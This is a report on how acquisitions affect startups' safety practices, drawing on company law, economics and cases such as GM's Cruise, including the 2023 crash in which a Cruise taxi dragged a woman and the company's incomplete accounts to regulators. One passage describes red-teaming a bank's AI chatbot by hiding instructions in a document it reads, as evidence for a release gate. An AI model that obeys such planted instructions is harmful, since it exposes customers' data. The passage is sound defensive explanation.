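# What happens to safety practices when safety-focused startups are acquired

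## What is bought, and what counts as a safety practice

An acquisition gives one company control of another through the purchase of all or a majority of its shares. Large technology firms routinely acquire young companies for their products, patents or engineers. Some of these companies make products that can hurt people, such as driverless cars, or build AI systems that they publicly worry will be misused. Such a company usually has some safety practices, such as tests the product must pass, staff who can object, and perhaps outsiders with a right to inspect it. After the sale, the parent company controls these practices and may keep, expand, underfund or end them.

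What happens to a safety practice after an acquisition depends partly on the legal form of the deal, which determines who owns the technology, who employs the staff, and who has to answer to a regulator or a court.

### Four forms of deal

In a full purchase, the buyer takes every share, but the company remains a separate legal entity. It still owns its technology, employs its staff, holds its permits and answers for its accidents. Amazon bought Zoox, a Californian developer of driverless taxis, this way in 2020, and announced that Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, and its co-founder Jesse Levinson would continue to lead it "as a standalone business". A parent can instead move the engineers onto its own payroll and the patents into its own name, in which case the parent is responsible for whatever those engineers build next. OpenAI (2026) took an approach closer to this when it announced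 the purchase of Promptfoo, a startup that makes tools for testing AI systems. It plans to build the technology directly into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses.

When a buyer takes a majority stake, the startup remains the same legal entity but has several owners. The parent can outvote the others, but they may still hold contractual rights that can affect safety. General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a driverless-car startup, in 2016 for at least $1 billion, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, and later brought in outside investors. One of them, SoftBank's Vision Fund, invested $900 million in 2018 and owed a further $1.35 billion once Cruise began operating cars with no human driver, as Fortune (2022) reported. The decision that a car was ready to drive itself therefore also triggered that second payment. GM bought out SoftBank in 2022, raising its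 own stake to about 80%, and announced in February 2025 that it owned the whole company (GM, 2025).

Selling a division takes more legal work, because a division often has no legal existence separate from its owner. The seller can put the staff and technology into a subsidiary and sell the shares, or it can sell the assets piece by piece under a contract that specifies which staff and liabilities are included. Uber sold its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), to the startup Aurora as a subsidiary. Wachtell Lipton's *Uber in the sale of its autonomous vehicle technologies subsidiary* identifies that subsidiary as Apparate USA. According to Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020), Uber gave Aurora the unit and $400 million in cash, and received 26% of Aurora. The unit's employees and outside investors got another 14%. Aurora became the owner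 and employer, but Uber kept a large financial interest in how fast the cars reached the road.

The licence-and-hire deal is the newest form. A large firm hires a startup's key people and pays to license its technology, without buying the company. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that these deals are attractive because American law makes the parties to a large acquisition notify the competition authorities and wait, and companies using licence-and-hire deals have proceeded as if that law did not apply. Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi, set the pattern in March 2024. Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. Nearly all of Inflection's seventy employees left for Microsoft, according to *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026). Amazon took about two thirds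 of Adept's staff and a quarter of Covariant's, and Meta's deal with Scale AI came with a 49% stake.

In these deals, the hiring firm employs the people, while the startup keeps its technology because the licence is typically non-exclusive. Each company is responsible for its own products. At a panel summarised by Cornerstone Research, one speaker described the deals as "coordinated hiring events" that let buyers avoid the target's liabilities. If the startup promised to test a product before release, that promise stays with the startup, but the people who knew how to run the test now work for a firm that did not make the promise.

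### Safety practices on paper and in use

Safety culture is how an organisation weighs safety against its other goals in practice, as shown by its spending, its reporting and its decisions to stop work. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) defines it as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies behind an organisation's approach to safety. Outsiders can't observe values directly, and the NTSB also judged by conduct when it investigated a fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, had a policy of testing its safety drivers for drugs before and during employment, but the driver in the crash had never taken a test. The agency found that driver impairment was not a factor in the crash, but it treated the gap between the policy and the practice as evidence about the culture.

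A safety management system is a formal programme that organisations borrowed from aviation. The NTSB recommended that ATG adopt one with four parts. Safety policy defines who is responsible for what. Risk management involves finding hazards and deciding what to do about them, and safety assurance involves checking that the controls work once they are in place. Safety promotion covers training and communication. ATG expected to need four or five years to build its system, so a company can easily be sold while it is still building one.

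A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use matters as much as the evidence, because a good argument for driving at low speed in one city may be useless for driving on a motorway. A release gate is a test or approval that a system must pass before the company deploys it or expands its use.

For example, a company might want to remove the human driver from its cars in one district. In its safety case, it would claim that the cars can handle those streets at a given speed and in given weather, and would support the claim with test drives, simulations and an account of what the car does when a sensor fails. Under its safety management system, it would assign somebody to watch for hazards that the case had missed. The release gate might be a state permit. California has separate permits for testing with a person in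 the car, testing without one, and public deployment. By late January 2019 the state had approved 62 permits of the first kind, one of the second and none of the third, so approval at the later gates was not automatic. The company's safety culture would show in how people responded if a test went badly a week before the launch date.

For an AI model that will answer a bank's customers, the safety case might claim that strangers cannot trick the model into revealing account details. The evidence would come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that the model will read. The gate would be a rule that the model does not go live until it withstands the attacks. Again, the culture shows in how managers respond to a failed test. The difference between this gate and a state permit matters a great deal after a sale, because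 a new owner can quickly rewrite the company's own release rule but cannot abolish the permit.

### Three meanings of "independence"

Acquisition announcements often promise that the acquired company will stay independent, which can mean any of three separate things. Operating autonomy is the company's freedom to run its business without direction from its parent. Safety-staff independence is the ability of safety staff to report and block risks without being overruled by the people responsible for the product. Outside oversight is review by people whom neither the company nor its parent employs or controls.

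Suppose a supermarket chain buys Larkway, a hypothetical maker of driverless delivery vans. Larkway keeps its name, budget and chief executive, and nobody from the chain attends its meetings, so it has full operating autonomy. But its head of safety reports to the manager in charge of the launch, who refuses her request for another month of testing in the rain and sends the vans out. A university panel used to read Larkway's crash reports, but its contract ran out and nobody renewed it. Larkway therefore has operating autonomy but lacks independent safety staff and outside review. Now suppose the chain dismisses the chief executive and runs Larkway from head office, where a board committee gives the head of safety the power to ground the vans. Larkway's safety staff are now more independent than before, even though the company has lost its operating autonomy.

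Amazon's phrase about a standalone business refers to operating autonomy and doesn't address the other two. ATG's reforms after the Tempe crash concerned safety staff. Until then, the head of operations had also been the safety manager. The reforms moved the safety and training teams into a department separate from the engineers who developed and tested the cars. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, sought outside oversight.

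### The main cases

| Company | Buyer and date | Deal form | Safety commitments before the deal | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Google, 2014 | Full purchase | Founders made safety a condition of sale | Operates as Google DeepMind |
| Cruise | GM, 2016; sole owner from 2025 | Purchase, then majority stake, then full ownership | No safety term made public | Robotaxi business closed; technology goes into GM's driver-assistance system |
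| Zoox | Amazon, 2020 | Full purchase | Voluntary safety report to the federal regulator, 2018 | Runs driverless taxis |
| Uber ATG | Aurora, agreed December 2020 | Sale of a division | New safety department and a safety management system in progress, both after the 2018 crash | Absorbed into Aurora |
| Inflection AI | Microsoft, 2024 | Licence-and-hire | Signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments, 2023 | Separate company under new leaders, selling to businesses |
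| Promptfoo | OpenAI, announced March 2026 | Full purchase | Testing tools were the product | OpenAI is to build the tools into Frontier |

Zoox is the one carmaker in the table that still runs a taxi service under its own name. In July 2026 it won federal approval to charge for rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel, subject to state and local permission. Popa (2026) reports a limit of 2,500 cars a year in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, but Funk (2026) reports 2,500 over two years in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*. Zoox started its first airport service that September, according to Williams (2026) in *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, and about half of Cruise's remaining staff lost their jobs when the full takeover went through, according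 to Claims Journal (2025).

"Safety-focused" describes some of these companies better than others. It fits DeepMind best, because its founders raised safety as a term of the deal. Promptfoo sold safety testing, but that doesn't mean its own culture was cautious. Inflection's main product was a friendly companion. Cruise and Zoox had to be safe to operate, since a driverless taxi company whose cars hit people will lose its permits.

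ATG hardly fits the description. At the time of the Tempe crash it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety, and the NTSB found that its inadequate safety culture contributed to the death. It had begun to improve before the sale to Aurora, but the work was unfinished. FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash* quotes an NTSB investigator who called the company "transparent and cooperative", and *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) describes a pledge to publish more safety information, made less than four months before the deal.

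### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Six cases, spread across four legal forms and two industries, are too few to support any statistical claim. The cases also can't show what each company would have done if nobody had bought it. Without Amazon, Zoox might have kept all its safety engineers, or it might have run out of money and lost them all.

Comparing a company before and after its sale is a limited way to judge the sale's effect, because other things change at the same time. ATG set up its safety department after the crash, two years before Aurora agreed to buy ATG, so the large improvement in safety organisation between ATG in early 2018 and Aurora a few years later can't all be credited to the new owner. Regulators also changed their rules over these years, and the industry's prospects rose and fell.

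Some companies may sell because they are struggling. ABI Research's *As Valuations for Self-Driving Technology Craters, Amazon Buys Zoox* (2020) reports that Amazon paid $1.2 billion for a company that investors had valued at $3.2 billion two years earlier. ATG's outside investors had put in $1 billion at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise (2020), the law firm that advised Toyota on its investment. The sale to Aurora valued the unit at about $4 billion. A company that is short of money may cut its safety team whoever owns it, so if struggling companies are more likely to sell, cuts will tend to follow sales even where the parent did not cause them. The bias can also run in the parent's favour, when its money rescues a safety programme that was about to collapse.

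It is less clear whether the AI startups were struggling. Fridman's claim that licence-and-hire deals have all targeted successful companies seems too strong. Inflection had raised over $1.5 billion, but a startup can have a high valuation and weak prospects. Adept's investors had put in $414 million and, according to Hutchinson, only got their money back, which backers of a thriving startup would not usually accept.

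With so little to be had from comparison, much depends on the kind of record available for each case:

- Accident investigations, which draw on internal documents and interviews, but begin only after something has gone wrong.
- Regulatory filings, which come from the companies themselves and cover the matters that the rules ask about.
- Accounts by negotiators and staff, who know what the parties asked for and refused in private, and who often have reputations or grievances at stake.
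- Company records, which fix a promise to a date. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promised that their software would remain open source, for example, while TechInformed noted that OpenAI had given no timetable for bringing the testing features into Frontier.
- Statistical studies of acquisitions in other safety-critical industries, which have the numbers that driverless cars and AI lack but may not carry over.
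- Legal records such as charters, contracts and judgments, which show whether a protective term, meaning a provision written to preserve a mission, a safety rule or an overseer after the sale, gives anyone standing, the legal right to ask a court to enforce it.

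## What economic theory and company law predict

A sale could make a startup safer because a rich parent company usually has more to lose from an accident than the startup did. It could also make the startup less safe, because the parent decides what managers earn bonuses for and can change any practice that the contract of sale doesn't require it to keep. Company law also affects safety by determining whose interests the startup's directors must serve and who can sue them.

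### What the owner stands to lose

Economists call a firm "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such a firm behaves. A firm with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it can't pay more than it has. In the model, the firm spends x on care, the chance of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident does harm L. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)L, but a risk-neutral firm whose assets y are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y. It therefore takes too little care, and the poorer it is, the less it takes, until below some level of wealth it takes none.

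Suppose Larkway, the hypothetical maker of driverless vans, is worth $1 billion. Extra testing would cost $15 million and cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. That would prevent $25 million of harm on average, so the testing is worth doing. But Larkway can lose only the $1 billion it has, so its owners would gain only $5 million from the lower risk, and they skip the testing. If a supermarket chain that would bear the whole loss buys Larkway, it gains the full $25 million and pays for the testing.

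On these numbers, any owner with more than $3 billion at stake would test. A fall in valuation like Zoox's before its sale could put a company below that threshold even if its engineering stayed the same.

Suppose the testing also delays a launch, and the delay costs the chain $20 million. The testing then costs $35 million in all and still brings in only $25 million, so the chain skips it too. This decision can be justified if the $20 million reflects a real benefit that customers would have got from an earlier launch, because the testing and the delay together would then cost society more than the extra safety is worth. It is harder to defend if the launch is worth much more to the parent than to anyone else, for instance because it would beat a rival to a contract.

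An owner's wealth also affects whether it will run the vans. Without the testing, Larkway's owners expect to lose $10 million to accidents (1% of $1 billion), so they would launch for any profit above that. The chain would need at least $40 million to cover the testing and the remaining risk. A rich owner may close a business that a startup would have kept running. Closing it could be safer, even though all the unit's safety practices would end too.

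### Limited liability and reputation

The example assumed that the parent bears the whole loss, but often it does not. Under limited liability, a parent company, like any other shareholder, generally loses no more than it invested. If the chain keeps Larkway as a separate subsidiary, victims can claim Larkway's assets but usually not the supermarkets. The chain then has $1 billion at stake and the same weak incentive to test as the old owners had.

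Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary caused. Shavell lists this as a remedy because it reduces risk where the parent has money to lose and can control what the subsidiary does. A parent also gives up its protection from liability if it moves the subsidiary's engineers and vans into its own company. On this reasoning, a parent has less reason to pay for safety in a unit that stays "standalone" than in one it absorbs.

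The risk of damage to its reputation can restore the chain's incentive to test. If shoppers would stop using the supermarkets after a van killed somebody, the chain has more at stake than Larkway itself. It would pay for the $15 million of testing if it expected a death to do more than $2 billion of damage to its other business. If the cost of delaying the launch is included, the threshold rises to $6 billion.

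| Owner | Cost of testing | Owner's loss in an accident | Gain from testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $15m | $1bn | $5m | No |
| Parent that bears the whole loss | $15m | $5bn | $25m | Yes |
| The same parent, with a delayed launch | $35m | $5bn | $25m | No |
| Parent with limited liability | $15m | $1bn | $5m | No |
| Parent with limited liability and $3bn of damage to its other business | $15m | $4bn | $20m | Yes |
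| The same parent, with a delayed launch | $35m | $4bn | $20m | No |

The commercial damage from an accident can be far larger than the legal bill. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing put its litigation costs at more than $2.5 billion and its other costs at $20 billion, according to the Delaware court opinion *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). But the 737 MAX was one of Boeing's main products and carried its name. A parent company might lose much less from an accident at a small unit with its own brand.

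The startup's side of the calculation is also too simple. Founders who would lose everything in an accident may be more cautious than the averages suggest, while a startup with two months of cash left has little to lose and may gamble. The figures above also assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so testing would remove all of Larkway's expected liability instead of half. Larkway would then test once it was worth $1.5 billion. In Shavell's model, too, a lack of assets generally reduces safety less under negligence than under strict liability.

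Insurance is only a partial substitute for a rich owner, because poor firms tend to buy too little of it. A firm with $30,000 that insures itself against a $100,000 loss spends 70% of its premium on losses it would never have paid. A government can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can observe how careful the firm is. If they can't, the firm has less reason to be careful, because its own assets are no longer at risk. An insurer can easily check whether a van has a second sensor, but it would struggle to check whether engineers feel free to report hazards.

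Another remedy is to let only firms with enough assets do dangerous work. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) notes that such a rule may keep out poorer firms that ought to be allowed in. The rule would probably also push startups to sell themselves to richer companies.

### What the parent rewards

The example so far treats each company as a single person who adds up costs, but in practice managers make the decisions, and their own pay influences them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Time spent on one task leaves less for the others. On a flat salary, people will usually do a reasonable amount of each. A bonus for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest, so the best contract may have a weak bonus or none.

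It is much easier to see whether a van launched on time than whether it launched safely, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose the chain promises Larkway's manager $1 million for an on-time launch and another $1 million if there is no serious accident. She has a 99% chance of earning the safety bonus if she skips the extra testing and a 99.5% chance if she does it. The testing adds $5,000 to her expected pay but puts the $1 million launch bonus at risk. A parent that sincerely wants safety, and pays for it, can still give its manager a strong financial incentive to skip the testing.

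Part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's answer is that an employer can give hard-to-measure tasks to separate people and pay them a steady salary. Uber's ATG did something like this when it created a separate safety department after its fatal crash. The theory supports keeping safety staff independent even in a company where everybody means well.

A founder with a large shareholding loses money if the company's reputation collapses three years after a launch. If she sells her shares for cash and stays on as an employee, the parent company bears that loss. A large launch bonus is therefore more dangerous after the sale than before it.

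Startups also have measurable targets. SoftBank's second payment to Cruise depended on driverless operation, and SoftBank was an outside investor, not Cruise's parent. A parent that funds a unit from its own cash can free it from such deadlines, so a sale could reduce or increase launch pressure.

### What the contract leaves open

A startup's founders could try to write their safety practices into the contract of sale, but no contract can cover everything that might happen. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore based a theory of ownership on this incompleteness in papers from 1986 and 1990. They defined ownership as residual control, the right to make every decision that the contract does not settle.

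Suppose the contract requires Larkway to test its vans for thirty days in the rain before it enters a new city. Two years later, Larkway replaces its cameras and wants to use motorways. The contract does not specify whether it must repeat the thirty days, or whether drizzle counts as rain, so the chain decides. As the technology moves further from what the parties had in mind, more of the important decisions fall to the parent. A later section covers the contract terms that sellers have tried and how they turned out.

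Residual control also affects what people do before any dispute. In the theory, a person who expects somebody else to control an asset later has less reason to invest in it now. Larkway's engineers may not work for years on a testing method that fits only Larkway's vans if the chain can scrap it at any time. But the chain has more reason to spend on test tracks and computers, because nobody can take them away. On this view, a sale would tend to produce better equipment and less of the specialised work that depends on staff trusting the owner.

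Who exercises the owner's rights matters more than the rights themselves. Boeing's stockholders alleged that after Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker, in 1997, former McDonnell Douglas leaders took charge and moved Boeing's culture from safety towards profit. In that account, the buyer's safety culture suffered rather than the acquired company's. Zurn took the account from the stockholders' complaint, and no trial tested it.

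### Whom the directors serve

Delaware law matters most here because so many American companies incorporate there, though English company law governs DeepMind. Before a sale, a startup's directors owe duties to the company and all its stockholders, but after a full purchase the parent is the only stockholder. In *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.* (1988), Justice Walsh wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it only "in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders".

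Panhandle, a gas pipeline company, was about to distribute the shares of Anadarko, its oil and gas subsidiary, to its own stockholders. The day before the distribution, Anadarko's board voted three to two for contract changes that favoured Panhandle. All three directors in the majority had posts at Panhandle or its other subsidiaries. Anadarko's general counsel had warned the board that it owed a duty to the people about to become stockholders. The court acknowledged the "obvious one-sidedness" of the agreements but rejected Anadarko's challenge because Panhandle still owned every share when the board voted.

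The company's directors are unlikely to owe loyalty to road users or the founders who sold it if they owed none to people who would own it the next day. A Larkway director who wants to keep a test can argue that an accident would hurt the parent chain. If the chain disagrees, she has no separate duty to the public that would justify overruling it. Regulators' rules still bind the subsidiary, and injured people can still sue it.

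One qualification concerns directors' duties when a subsidiary is in financial trouble, which a serious accident could easily cause. Pileggi (2011), in *Duties of Directors of Wholly-Owned, Financially Troubled Subsidiaries*, pointed to academic work on the question and noted that Delaware's courts had not yet given clear guidance.

The other concerns partial ownership. The oil company ARCO owned 80.1% of a chemicals subsidiary when it arranged the subsidiary's sale, and a minority stockholder sued. In *McMullin v. Beran*, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a lower court should not have dismissed the case. GM owned about 80% of Cruise from 2022, so Cruise's other investors may have had similar protection, unless their contracts provided otherwise. Such investors can object when a parent mistreats them, but they do so to protect the value of their shares.

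### Who can rewrite the charter

Founders might instead put a safety mission in the company's charter, the founding document it files with the state. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* lets a company change almost anything in its charter, including its purposes. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. An acquirer that is the sole stockholder casts all the votes and can generally replace directors who refuse to propose the change.

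A charter can require a larger majority, say 90%, and only the same majority can remove that requirement. This is an obstacle when ownership is divided, but not when a parent company owns all the shares.

Delaware also lets companies with a mission incorporate as public benefit corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. A startup could name the safe development of AI as its benefit.

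The balancing duty has limited force. Directors do not owe a duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. To sue to enforce the balance, stockholders must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less. After a full acquisition, only the parent can sue, and it would be suing a board it chose. The company must also report on its mission to stockholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it, so the parent may be the only reader after the sale.

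The parent can also drop the public benefit altogether. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers. The current version has no such rule, so an ordinary majority is enough, and the old rule would not have stopped a sole stockholder anyway.

### What the parent's board must watch

The subsidiary's directors answer to the parent, whose own directors answer to its stockholders. The parent's directors have a duty of oversight, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for monitoring and reporting, or if they have one and knowingly ignore it. Stockholders who sue over a breach must show bad faith, and courts have called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

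The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty on matters of safety. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers received warnings that never reached the board. The court let the case proceed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that nominal compliance with food regulations was not a sufficient defense, because it did not mean the board itself was monitoring safety.

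In the Boeing case two years later, Zurn applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety. The stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the audit committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from its development until its grounding. The board did not meet until 25 days after the first crash, on an optional call. In February 2019 it decided to delay any investigation of its own, and the second crash followed within weeks. Zurn allowed the oversight claim against the directors to proceed but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. JD Supra reported that the directors later settled for $237.5 million.

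These cases give a parent's directors a personal reason to ask about safety. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021), in *Boeing*, point out that even independent directors may be liable to stockholders. But the duty protects stockholders against losses to their company, so victims cannot sue under it. It also applies most strongly to risks central to the company's business. Blue Bell's business was ice cream, and commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of Boeing's revenue in 2017. A driverless-taxi unit may be a tiny part of a retailer or a search company, and neither ruling settles whether the unit's safety is "mission critical" to such a parent.

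A sale could weaken oversight without anybody intending it. According to Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*, the *Marchand* decision matters for privately held companies as well as listed ones. The board of a startup with one dangerous product must monitor that product, and outside investors can sue if the board doesn't. After the sale, the subsidiary's board answers to the parent, whose own board may have more pressing concerns.

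### Four predictions

These arguments disagree about whether a sale helps safety overall, but they do suggest where it should help and where it should hurt.

1. Testing budgets should rise when the startup was short of money and the parent's own assets or name are at risk. They should rise less, or fall, when the unit remains a separate company under its own brand. A parent that spent heavily on safety in a small, separately branded unit would count against the prediction, unless the unit's regulator required the spending.

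2. Launch pressure should depend more on targets than on who owns the company. Where pay or funding depends on a launch date or a number of miles, managers should shorten tests and loosen release gates as the deadline approaches. This should happen less where safety staff have their own budget and a boss who isn't responsible for the launch. If units with strict launch targets delayed as readily as units without them, the multitask theory would be a poor guide to these companies.

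3. Disclosure to the public should shrink towards what regulators require, because the unit no longer has outside investors to inform. Reports to the parent's board should increase if the unit is central to the parent's business. Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm, drew from the Boeing ruling the lesson that boards should document their safety oversight in a form they can hand to stockholders who demand records. Those documents may stay private until somebody sues, so the public could learn less while the board learns more. A unit that kept publishing unflattering safety data voluntarily for years after its sale would be evidence against this.

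4. Outside oversight should last where the overseer has a legal power that the parent cannot cancel, such as a regulator's control over permits or a minority investor's right to sue. Where it depends on a promise, or on a charter that the parent can amend, it should end or lose its force the first time it would cost the parent something important. The clearest counterexample would be a voluntary panel that blocked a valuable launch and still had the power to block the next one.

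## Accident investigations: Cruise under General Motors

Cruise was three years old and had about forty engineers when GM announced in March 2016 that it was buying the company. GM (2016) promised that Cruise would operate as "an independent unit", but placed it inside GM's own autonomous vehicle team, under a GM vice president. Seven and a half years later, a Cruise taxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Two state agencies, the federal road safety regulator and federal prosecutors took action over what Cruise had told the authorities about the crash. The inquiries that followed made public what Cruise's managers wrote to each other that night, but much less is public about GM.

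### Who ran Cruise, and what GM asked of it

GM put $592 million into Cruise in 2017 and more than $10 billion over eight years, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to...* (Mathews, 2024). By 2023 Cruise had nearly 4,000 employees. GM owned about 79% of the company, according to the investigation report Cruise (2024) released after the crash.

Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, had chaired Cruise's board since 2018. GM executives held four of the seven seats when Mathews described the board in May 2024. Cruise sent mileage reports to the board and to GM's senior managers, and told them about every major incident. GM's head of product safety and one of its lawyers met regularly with Cruise's leaders. But GM trusted those leaders with daily operations, including legal matters and relations with the press and regulators.

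Dan Ammann, previously GM's president, became Cruise's chief executive in 2019 and left at the end of 2021. Barra fired him, according to *Barra confronts a litany of GM hurdles* (2023), a Bloomberg story that ran in The Star. If she fired him for being too careful, that would be strong evidence of pressure from the parent. Asia Business Daily's *Self-Driving Dream in Jeopardy... GM Faces Growing Concerns Amid 'Cruise' Turmoil* describes Ammann as putting safety before speed and delaying Cruise's testing goals. Mathews instead reports a quarrel over when Cruise should sell shares to the public. Kyle Vogt, the co-founder who replaced Ammann, expanded quickly. But Cruise had started its driverless ride service in San Francisco in September 2021, while Ammann was still in charge, so his removal can't have caused the launch.

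An investor presentation from about 2021 projected that Cruise would bring in $50 billion of revenue by 2030. At the time, Barra was planning to double GM's own revenue to $280 billion. Cruise publicly aimed for $1 billion by 2025, and one person who worked there told Mathews that the internal goal for 2023 was $150 million. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, up from $1.36 billion in the same months of 2022. Vogt was a constant presence on GM's calls with investors.

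GM's own demands are harder to establish. The most direct testimony comes from a former employee, who described "a constant undertone that GM was watching" and that it expected Cruise to get on the road and catch up with its rival Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. This is one person's impression and doesn't show that GM gave such an instruction. GM was more cautious than Cruise on at least one question. Vogt wanted GM to start building large numbers of the Origin, a shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals, before the federal regulator had approved it. Cruise hoped to have 2,500 in 2023 and 60,000 in 2026, but GM would build only a few test models before approval.

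Cruise had its own release gate, called a Launch Readiness Review. Before Cruise could run more cars, operate for longer hours or cover a larger area, about a dozen measures all had to be "green". Bloomberg's sources said that Vogt started softening these measures so that Cruise could win customers in each city before Waymo arrived. For example, Cruise cars occasionally drove through the caution tape around construction sites, and Vogt decided this was tolerable if it didn't happen often. In June 2022, a dozen Cruise cars stopped together and blocked an intersection, and some managers questioned whether the company should expand to more cities. The next month, Vogt announced Cruise would enter Phoenix and Austin.

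Former employees disagreed about how ready the cars were. One told Mathews that Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the 2022 launch, with billions of simulated miles and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers, and that it shrank or stopped the fleet when small problems came up afterwards. Another said the vehicles "were not ready". They may have disagreed partly because they were describing different periods. Several people said Cruise changed in 2023, when Vogt concentrated on growth, and one of them claimed that he was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night".

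### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. a woman crossing against a red light stopped in the path of a Nissan. Its driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, then fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise and found that the taxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. She had been lying in its lane for less than a second. The taxi had begun to brake but had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it reached her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

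The taxi then began to pull over, which was much harder to defend. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the car had been hit. The car would make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but pull over to the outermost lane after a less severe side impact. Its lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the adjacent lane, so the software classed the collision as a side impact.

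The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on, looking for a place to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Cruise had programmed its cars to search for a stopping place for up to 100 feet. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

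### The next day

Cruise's staff opened an online "war room" that night. The discussion soon turned to news stories that blamed the taxi for the whole crash and didn't mention the Nissan. The best video they had showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. At 12:53 a.m. Cruise put out a statement that left out the dragging, because the people writing it didn't know the taxi had dragged her. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood behind the taxi, but nobody passed this on to the leaders. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but no employee got a notification until 6:28.

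At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted a message in the war room channel, which had 77 employees in it. Using data from the centre in Arizona where staff monitored the cars, he had worked out that the taxi had driven on for one or two car lengths after its first stop. A colleague asked whether the woman was under the car while it moved, and Wood replied that he believed so. More than a hundred people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed, and the senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

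The leaders decided to leave the public statement as it was. They thought editing it would damage their credibility, according to one person interviewed by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and GM. Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, although senior members of the team now knew this was false. Several news organisations published the claim.

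The government briefings began that morning. A Cruise lawyer considered the car's movement the "Biggest issue candidly", according to notes from the preparation for the briefing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The team prepared an answer in case somebody asked about it, but did not plan to raise it. Cruise usually played the video, let it "speak for itself" and waited for questions. Wood played it from home over a poor internet connection.

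| Audience on 3 October | Video | Did they discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office, morning | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Cut out repeatedly; Wood also paused it after the first impact and did not restart it | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Most Cruise staff recalled the full video, with glitches; the DMV recalled one that ended at the first stop | No |
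| California Public Utilities Commission, phone call around 12:30 p.m. | Cruise's employee said he offered it; the commission's analyst said he did not | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, several times, without problems | Yes, after the officials asked |

Two of the four Cruise employees at the last meeting had never seen the full video. One of them recalled thinking, "what the hell, why is the car moving again". After the DMV meeting, one employee reportedly told a colleague they were "kind of lucky they didn't ask".

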